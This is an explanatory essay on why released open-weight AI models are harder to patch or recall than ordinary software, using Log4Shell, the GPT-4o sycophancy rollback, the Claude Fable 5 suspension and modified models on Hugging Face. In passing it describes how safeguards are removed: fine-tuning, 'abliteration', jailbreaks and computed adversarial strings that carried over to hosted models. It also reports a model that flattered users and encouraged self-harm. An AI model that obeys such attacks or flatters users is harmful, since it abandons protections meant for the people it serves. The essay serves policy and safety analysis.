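# Repurposing AI models after release: how they differ from traditional software

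## What a developer hands over when releasing a program or a model

A large AI model, like those behind today's chatbots, consists of a very large file of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some developers keep the file on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish the file, and anyone can then copy it, retrain the model for another job and pass the result on. Repurposing a model, or any other program, means making it do something its developer did not intend or does not permit. This includes good uses, such as a clinic adapting a chat model to its own paperwork, and bad ones, such as a fraudster retraining a model to stop it from refusing requests.

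How far released AI models differ from traditional software depends on what the developer hands over in each case. The two are often contrasted on the grounds that a company that discovers a fault in its software can send out a repair. But people also copy, alter and pass on ordinary programs, often without the developer's knowledge.

### Source code, binaries and updates

Programmers write software as source code, which is step-by-step instructions for the computer in a language such as C. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, which the computer can run but people can read only with great difficulty. Commercial vendors mostly release only the binary, while open-source projects also publish the source code. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the Linux kernel, the core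 of the Linux operating system, as its example. Humans programmed the kernel, other developers can read and change its source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from that source.

When a user reports a fault, a programmer finds the lines responsible, rewrites them and compiles the program again. The developer then distributes the change as a patch, which is installed either automatically or by the computer's owner. Copies whose owners ignore the patch keep the fault. If the software runs on the developer's own servers, as webmail does, the developer updates it there, and users get the new version the next time they log in.

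### Weights, training and running a model

A language model acquires its abilities through training rather than from a developer writing them line by line. The developer builds a neural network, a set of simple processing units connected in layers, and feeds it examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the raw model further on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into, for instance, an assistant that answers politely and declines certain requests.

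Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay the same, and the computer combines them with what the user types. A product usually contains more than the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface and adds web access and content processing. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse, and others are in the surrounding system, such as a filter that blocks suspicious questions. A developer can publish the filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off.

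A model's weights are billions of numbers, which are even harder for a person to interpret than a program's binary. But people can change a model's behaviour without understanding its weights, by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, which takes some computing time. To change a program, a programmer has to understand at least the relevant part of it.

### Forms of access

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) require nothing more in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, so the developer may keep the training data and code secret and restrict how the model is used. Each category also has a variant in which the developer provides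 more, which makes four main forms of access.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Send prompts and use the answers | Monitor use, filter prompts and answers, update the model for everyone at once, cut off an account or close the service |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | Also train a private variant on examples of the user's own, within the provider's rules | Everything in the row above, and also screen the training examples |
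| Downloadable weights | Run the model on any sufficiently powerful computer, retrain it at will, remove filters, share copies and variants | Publish a new version and urge people to switch; ask download sites to remove the file. It cannot by itself monitor, filter, update or cut off copies already out |
| Weights with data and code | Also study how the training went, and train a new model with other data or another design | The same as for downloadable weights |

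Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the break in this spectrum at the point where the weights become public, and the right-hand column supports this. Releasing the data and code as well lets users do more, but by then the developer has few controls left to lose. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), an operator that serves a single copy can monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire it. For models with public weights, the paper describes a growing family of derivatives that people fine-tune, compress, merge with other models and upload again.

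In April 2025, OpenAI returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI has no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month.

A provider's control over a hosted model has a drawback for users. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the provider can change the model without notice, whereas people who run their own copy can keep the same version for as long as they like. The control is also incomplete. Customers can sometimes train safeguards away through the provider's fine-tuning service, and a competitor can train a new model on the hosted model's answers (distillation) without seeing the weights.

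A downloaded model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. That hardware cost about $200,000, not including servers. A model with 8 billion weights, distilled from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, could run on a personal computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that one such group can pass its altered version on to many others.

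### Who decides what it is for

Developers decide what a program can do by writing its functions, though users may use those functions in ways the developers didn't expect. For example, a lyricist could use a spreadsheet designed for budgets to keep a song in metre, with one line of the song in each row and one syllable in each cell. A formula counts the filled cells, and a rule turns the row red when the line is too long. The spreadsheet's developers wrote every operation the lyricist relies on. If the lyricist wants the program to suggest a rhyme, someone will have to write new code.

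The lyricist can ask a language model for a second verse in the same metre, even if a company has set up the model to answer questions about phone bills. The model will write one unless the company has blocked such requests. Nobody wrote a verse-writing function for it. The model acquired the ability in pre-training, along with many others, and a one-sentence request is enough to use it. If the verse is dull, an engineer who has the weights can retrain the model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics alone so that it writes in his style.

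*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes foundation models as intermediary assets, which developers adapt before putting them to use, and warns that their effects on society are harder to understand than those of systems with well-specified purposes. The difference from traditional software is probably one of degree. Spreadsheets are unusually general programs, many of them include a scripting language, and an operating system can serve almost any purpose. But someone has to program each new function in such software, whereas a model may need only a sentence or a modest set of examples. A developer who tests a model before release therefore cannot simply list its purposes and test each one.

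### Open source, open weights and the licence

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma trace the confusion to the history of software, where openness depended on one component, the source code. They count eight components in an AI system, including the data, weights, code and system prompt (standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text). A developer can open or close each one separately.

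Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI release qualifies as open source only if it includes the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Volunteers who checked existing models against the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

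There is some disagreement about how much the missing parts matter, but the positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. The Open Source Initiative holds that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have built a rival to Llama 3 out of Llama 2, because training compresses the data and discards much of it, so outsiders cannot recover it from the model. Building a successor therefore requires the data, but an open-weight release is open enough for repurposing, which requires only the weights.

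The licence sets out what people are allowed to do, but their ability to do it depends on the files, hardware and skill they have. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta grants them separate permission, and it lists forbidden uses. Such terms presumably influence a bank that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. They did not prevent "badLlama", a version with all the original safeguards removed, which Nobel and colleagues think plausibly violates the licence. Making the licence stricter or more permissive would not have changed how hard the safeguards were to remove.

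### Five properties and a three-part claim

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

1. Broader access: nearly anyone can obtain the weights, since limits on who may have them are hard to enforce, as Meta's release of the first LLaMA model showed in March 2023.
2. Greater customisability: users can fine-tune the model, delete some of its weights or store them in fewer digits, and they can train away its safeguards.
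3. Local adaptation and inference: a hospital or bank can retrain and run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to the developer.
4. Inability to rescind access: the developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but existing copies remain and people can go on sharing them.
5. Inability to monitor or moderate use: by default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model.

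They qualify some of these claims. Customers can remove the safeguards of some closed models too, by fine-tuning them. A developer may still be able to monitor the use of an open model when a commercial host serves it, because the host knows which model it is running and may cooperate.

However, the list compares open models only with closed models, not with ordinary software. Four of the five properties apply about as well to a downloaded program such as Linux: people can get it, run it on their own machines, keep it even if its developers object, and use it unobserved. A model does seem easier to customise, since people can use examples to change it without the understanding a programmer needs to change a program.

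The usual warning about open weights makes three claims, each of which should be checked against downloaded software. One is that the developer cannot patch the copies. Tse and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while updates to open weights work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. But a patch for a downloaded program also works only if users install it. If models are harder to patch than software, the difference must lie in the repair itself, in whether a developer can find a fault among billions of weights and fix it without breaking something else.

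A developer also cannot recall an open model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels both state this plainly. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Released software seems at first to be in the same position.

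Özcan and colleagues warn that users can get past a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a prompt to evade them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, but identifies filtering dangerous material from the training data as the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. How easily a model can be repurposed therefore depends on the safeguard and the ability in question, and on how much data, computation and skill the job takes.

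## Why a fault in a model cannot be patched like a software bug

To patch a program, a programmer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them and tests the change. The publisher then releases the new version for users to install, usually with a digital signature that lets them check where it came from and that nobody has altered it. Any of these steps can go wrong. A fault in an AI model cannot be patched this way because there are no faulty lines to find.

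### The Log4Shell patch

Log4j is a free software component for the Java programming language that records what a computer system is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers when the text it was recording contained a certain kind of instruction. Eight years later, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba realised that outsiders could use the feature to take over computers. An attacker only had to get the right line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, and Log4j would fetch and run the attacker's code.

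The engineer reported this flaw, now known as Log4Shell, by email on 24 November 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the email identified the vulnerable code and included a working demonstration. Apache was reviewing a fix by 29 November, added it to the source code on 5 December and tagged a trial version the next day. When a Chinese security firm posted about the flaw on social media, Apache brought the release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, sixteen days after the email.

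That version switched the lookups off by default. The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reports that the next one, 2.16, removed the code that handled them in log messages. This was necessary because the first fix was incomplete in certain unusual configurations, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*. Researchers then found two further flaws in Log4j, and each needed another version. The patching was messy, but the programmers knew from the start which feature was at fault and could delete it without affecting anything else Log4j did.

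### Copies that stayed vulnerable

Getting the patch installed took much longer than writing it. Apache had no list of the organisations or products that used Log4j, so everyone had to search their own systems. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response. According to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*, the president of the Apache Software Foundation told the US Senate in February 2022 that about 30% of downloads were still of the unpatched version more than a month after the patches came out.

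The share has fallen since then, but it seems to have stopped falling. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports that the software company Sonatype put it at 40% for 2022 and 13% almost three years after the discovery. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) again found about 13%, or some 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million that year. The share was 9% in the United States and 29% in India. A download isn't the same as an installation, since one company may fetch the same file many times. But the firm Contrast Security measured running systems and found a similar share, with 12% of Java applications still using vulnerable versions in late 2024, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* The Cyber Safety Review Board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

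Hardly any users of vulnerable Log4j versions want the flaw. Sonatype says they delay updating mostly because developers leave a component alone once it works, and many don't know they have Log4j because another component included it. A missing fix is rarely the reason, since about 95% of the vulnerable components that people downloaded already had a safer version, and only around 0.5% had no fix at all.

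### The same steps for a model

Suppose testers find that a downloadable chat model recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug when a question is worded in a particular way. They can report this as easily as a software flaw, and the developer can reproduce it by typing in the same question. But nobody can point to a faulty line of code, because the program that runs the model is working as it should. The bad answer comes from the model's weights, billions of which also contribute to its answers about cooking or tax.

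*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why repairs to models tend to be imperfect. Researchers don't understand the inner workings of advanced models well enough to reliably locate the source of a failure. Some faults, such as social biases, come from the training data, and removing them completely may be impossible. Others come from how language models work in general. For instance, a model that reads a web page for its user cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in the page.

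The developer could correct the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes retraining as prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning the existing model on better answers costs far less, but it can also change other behaviour that depends on the same weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Those researchers were introducing a fault, but fine-tuning to remove one works through the same mechanism.

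Testing is incomplete for ordinary software as well, since most programs accept more inputs than anyone could try. However, a programmer who has changed one function can look up which other parts of the program use it and test those. The developer of a model cannot narrow the tests this way, because the model's answer to any question might depend on the weights that changed. Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release.

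Even if the developer produces better weights, downloaded copies have no built-in way to check for them. The same is true of Log4j, which reached most of its users inside other products. People who want the new weights may also have fine-tuned the old ones, and they would probably have to repeat that work on the corrected model and test it again. Hosted models avoid this problem, but OpenAI still dealt with the flattering version of GPT-4o by going back to an earlier one instead of correcting it.

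### Model editing

The closest equivalent to changing a few lines of code is model editing, also called knowledge editing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines it as a controlled change that makes a trained model adopt new facts without retraining it from scratch or erasing unrelated abilities. Each edit pairs a question with the answer the model should now give.

Some methods for changing a fact in a model assume that particular weights hold that fact, and they find and change those weights. Others train a second model to work out the necessary changes. A third group leaves the original weights alone and stores the new facts in added components or in an external collection of texts.

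Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out four standards for a good edit. Suppose that an engineer edits a model because a company has a new chief executive:

- Reliability: the model gives the new name when asked the question used in the edit.
- Generalisation: it also gives the new name when someone words the question differently.
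- Locality: its answers about other companies stay as they were.
- Portability: it can reason from the new fact, for example by naming the company when asked what the new chief executive runs.

Ren and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a small change to the weights can have wide effects. Each layer of a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the case of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Over many inputs, the points vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. An edit shifts the points, and what matters is how large the shift is compared with the usual variation in the same direction:

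R = |c| ÷ (σ / √n)

Here c is the shift the edit causes in a given direction, n is the number of inputs, and σ (a "singular value") measures how strongly the points vary in that direction, so σ / √n is their typical size there. If R is greater than 1, the edit has moved the points by more than their typical size in that direction. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, σ was over 100 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest, so a shift that is negligible in the strongest direction can far exceed the points' typical size in the weakest. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions. Later layers then work with the distorted numbers, and further edits add to the distortion.

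The formula doesn't show that the weak directions matter for the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they do, so the case against editing depends mainly on experiments. In their experiments, the methods that changed weights consistently damaged core abilities such as reasoning. They also tested a simple alternative that stored the corrections as text, looked up the relevant one and gave it to the model along with the question. It did better in every condition they tried. A company that runs its own chatbot can use this method, but it's less useful as a safeguard in a released model, because people who download the weights can leave the lookup out.

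Editing can also do damage that the usual tests miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights. Anand then tested the model on 174 facts that the edits had not touched, each time supplying a passage that either agreed with what the model had learned or contradicted it. After the gentlest form of editing, its score on a general multiple-choice test stayed at 62.75%, but the model became worse at judging which passages to rely on. Its error rate on the quarter of decisions it was most confident about rose from about 22% to 34%. Random changes to the weights, matched in size to an edit, did almost no harm of this kind.

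Anand also ran a deliberately hard test, in which the model received a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question, and accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Anand then traced the damage from another editing method, which changes five layers. No single layer's changes reproduced the damage, so an engineer who checked the layers one at a time would have missed it. Undoing the changes in any one layer removed only about half of it.

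After editing, three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried dropped to the level of guessing on the multiple-choice test, even though Anand used the published settings for two of the three methods involved. The standard measure of editing success stayed at 100% throughout.

A developer with one fault to repair might need only a few edits rather than a thousand. Results also vary between methods. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LiveEdit, a method designed for repeated editing, held steady over 100 successive edits, while the paper's own method dropped to near zero on several measures after only ten. So editing may be good enough for correcting a handful of facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, however, argues that many edits only appear to work. According to the paper, they steer the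 model towards the desired answer by a shortcut, and benchmarks miss this because they don't include cases where the new answer would be wrong.

Safety faults are probably even harder to fix. A wrong date has one correct replacement, but a tendency to help users poison someone can appear in many different conversations, so no single question and answer captures it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant for that kind of fault. The developer trains the model further to remove a body of knowledge or an ability, rather than to replace a fact. The target might be knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. If unlearning worked completely, it would resemble the second Log4j fix, which removed the dangerous code.

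Developers can train a model to unlearn specific knowledge, but so far this mostly doesn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples, which suggests that the training often only suppresses the knowledge. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Unlearning may still be worthwhile for a hosted model, whose users can't retrain it freely. For downloadable weights, researchers are working on unlearning methods that better resist tampering, but these can only protect models that developers have yet to release.

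### Who wants the repair

A company that runs a vulnerable copy of Log4j has good reason to install the patch, even if it is slow to do so, because it is the likely victim of an attack. If the developer of a chat model releases a version that refuses to write fraudulent emails, a fraudster who runs the old version has no reason to install it.

Seger and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They point out that patches for traditional software make it work better or protect the user from harm, whereas safety updates to a model often remove abilities it had before. This can discourage harmless users as well as criminals from updating. Their example is someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would lose that ability by updating. They add that such users may have a reason not to tell anyone about flaws they find.

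Security patches for ordinary software mostly protect the people who install them, but many safety updates for models protect someone else. This difference doesn't hold for every fault. If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, the patient is harmed, and the clinic will want the repair as much as any user of Log4j. Ordinary software also sometimes has restrictions that protect other people. Some image editors refuse to open scans of banknotes, and a counterfeiter who has an older version is unlikely to upgrade.

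The difficulty of patching models affects how people should publicise flaws in them. Security researchers usually tell the vendor first and the public later, after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. In 2019 OpenAI borrowed this idea when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, calling the release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that openness helps defenders prepare.

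Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that either side of the debate could rely on the comparison with software. In their framework, publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers if they can use it and would not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if an effective defence exists and can reach the people who need it. By this standard, disclosing software flaws tends to favour defenders, because attackers can often find the flaws independently, while vendors can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically.

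AI misuse, by contrast, often exploits the way people deal with one another. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, and accept that where the harm comes from a defect in the technology, fixing the technology is a key part of the solution.

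Log4Shell suggests that their view of software was too optimistic. They wrote that patches fully resolve a vulnerability and spread easily, but Apache's first patch was incomplete and millions of downloads still lack any patch. Seger and colleagues are more cautious, and acknowledge that users of open-source software fail to install updates more often than not. Software and models still differ, though less than they claimed. Anyone who wanted to get rid of Log4Shell could do so, while people imitated or defrauded with the help of a model cannot control which version the criminals run.

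Seger and colleagues also describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could respond to the disclosure by filtering such strings or updating their models for everyone, but nobody could do the same for the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's computers.

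### Better successors

Developers often respond to faults in an open model by releasing a better one, which can seem like a patch. Users willing to switch may find the new model even more attractive than a patch, because it usually has other improvements as well, whereas Log4j 2.16 offered users only safety.

Even in ordinary software, replacing a component takes more work than patching it. Sonatype gives the example of commons-lang, a widely used Java component whose developers introduced an incompatible successor over a decade ago. Moving to the successor means rewriting a lot of code, so many large companies have stayed with the old version. After a fix for a newly published flaw came out in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads in the following months were still vulnerable. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own records and checked the results would face similar work if it moved to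 a new one.

The main weakness of the argument is that releasing a successor does not change existing copies of the old model. A fraudster can keep using the old model, or take the new one and try to remove its safeguards. The old model matters less over time for some purposes, because newer models overtake it and defenders adapt. This helps little where the old model is already good enough for the task, such as imitating a voice or producing a fake nude image of a real person.

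### Repairing the targets

Even if nobody can repair the copies, people can still strengthen what criminals use them against. A bank can stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity and call the customer back on a known number. A software company can look for flaws in its code and fix them before an attacker's model finds them. Bengio and colleagues place such measures last in a series of defences, after safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a growing emphasis on them, because prevention has gaps and misuse has grown steeply, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual imagery.

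A bank that defends its own systems against misuse of a model has the incentive that makes software patching work, because it is both the potential victim and the one that installs the repair. Shevlane and Dafoe expect digital systems to be the easiest to change on a large scale, and physical and social ones to be much more expensive. Automatic detection of AI-generated material is of limited help because attackers can train their models to evade the detector. Catching a cloned voice might also require monitoring everyone's phone calls. People can do hardly anything in advance to keep their photographs from being turned into fake nudes.

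Even when the target is ordinary software, defenders depend on installing patches, which is slow. Three years after the Log4Shell fix, about one in eight Java applications was still vulnerable to it.

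## What happens when a developer tries to withdraw a release

A developer that cannot repair a faulty model can try to recall it, which means distributing no new copies and putting the existing ones out of use. Deleting the download page does only the first. Recalling a hosted model is fairly easy because every copy is on computers that the provider owns or rents.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the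 previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI had missed the fault before launch. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Because it had kept the earlier weights, it could switch everyone back to them within days. A developer who publishes weights on similarly mixed evidence can't switch everyone back if the model turns out to be faulty.

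In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the statement that announced the rollback, the company was still testing fixes for the underlying problem.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a much broader withdrawal. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in cybersecurity received Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

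According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user that night. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a minor finding. Cutting off access amounted to a recall because no customer had a copy of the model to keep using.

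The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited the vulnerability. Anthropic responded by adding an automatic filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), and Fable returned for everyone the next day, less than three weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

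The suspension took a product off the market but probably did little to limit access to the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could have used it to write the exploit code throughout the suspension.

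### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has shown 3,626,226 downloads in a single month (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b*, 2025). As with Log4j, there are probably fewer users than downloads, but a recall would have to reach every copy, because anyone who keeps one can share it again.

If OpenAI found a fault in gpt-oss-120b as serious as the one in GPT-4o, it could not repeat any of the steps it took in April, because the people who run the model write their own system prompts and OpenAI cannot replace the weights on their computers. It could only ask users to switch to a better version.

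A developer that withdrew an openly licensed model would have trouble even telling users that they must stop using it. On its *gpt-oss-120b* page for programmers, OpenAI advertises the model's permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently and irrevocably permits people to use and share the work. If OpenAI asked users to stop, a company that kept using the model would normally be within its rights.

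People have also altered many of the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. OpenAI had approved the release after testing a version that it had deliberately altered for misuse. Releasing a replacement would not change the versions that others have made.

### Copies of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

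Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. One request to GitHub concerned a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The requests made the model a little harder to find, but people kept sharing it and building on it. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. There was little point in pursuing the old copies by July, when Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

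The company Runway deliberately released Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, on Hugging Face in October 2022, but later changed its mind. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the image collection that supplied the model's training data, included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

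Runway deleted the model's page in late August 2024 without explaining why. Many programs automatically fetched the model from that address and now got an error message. Users soon uploaded the same files to a new page on Hugging Face, labelled as a mirror of the old one, and programmers changed the address in their software.

The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserved the right to restrict use of the model remotely if someone broke the terms. It also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But nothing in the files let Runway enforce either clause.

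Announcing a withdrawal in advance can encourage people to make copies. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a website for image-generating models, said it would ban models designed to produce likenesses of real people. Users had used these models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to archive them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

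### Modified models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's decisions about what to remove matter a good deal because so many copies pass through it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, found more than 6,500 models there in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Uploaders choose the tags, so some of these models may still refuse certain requests, and others without safeguards may have no such tag.

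Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model that merely no longer refuses requests. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also remained available. Its creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of the three.

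There is an argument for leaving at least some of them up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply makes a model answer questions. A novelist or a security researcher may have good reasons to want such a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering the results to everyone was a different matter. If Woodward is right, removing these models from the platform mainly hinders people who lack the skill or patience to make their own.

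Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is similar. After reporters sent it a list of offending models in July 2025, it removed some but did not ban the uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Many other such tools were still on the site.

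Hugging Face also runs some models on its own computers, through small web apps called Spaces. It could monitor and filter these much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards on them. So the platform's weak control over harmful models is partly a choice, even though it can't control copies on other people's computers.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

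Software companies face the same problem when people copy their programs illegally. Cobalt Strike, for example, is a commercial tool that security testers use to break into a client's network with the client's permission and then control the affected machines from a server, as a real attacker would. Criminals use it too, mostly in "cracked" copies with the licence check removed. Microsoft has linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

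On 31 March 2023 Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, obtained an order from a federal court in New York together with Microsoft and the healthcare security group Health-ISAC. The order allowed them to work with internet providers to disrupt the servers that criminals used with cracked copies of the tool. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a week of police action in several countries. The police gave internet providers a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use of Cobalt Strike, and the providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week.

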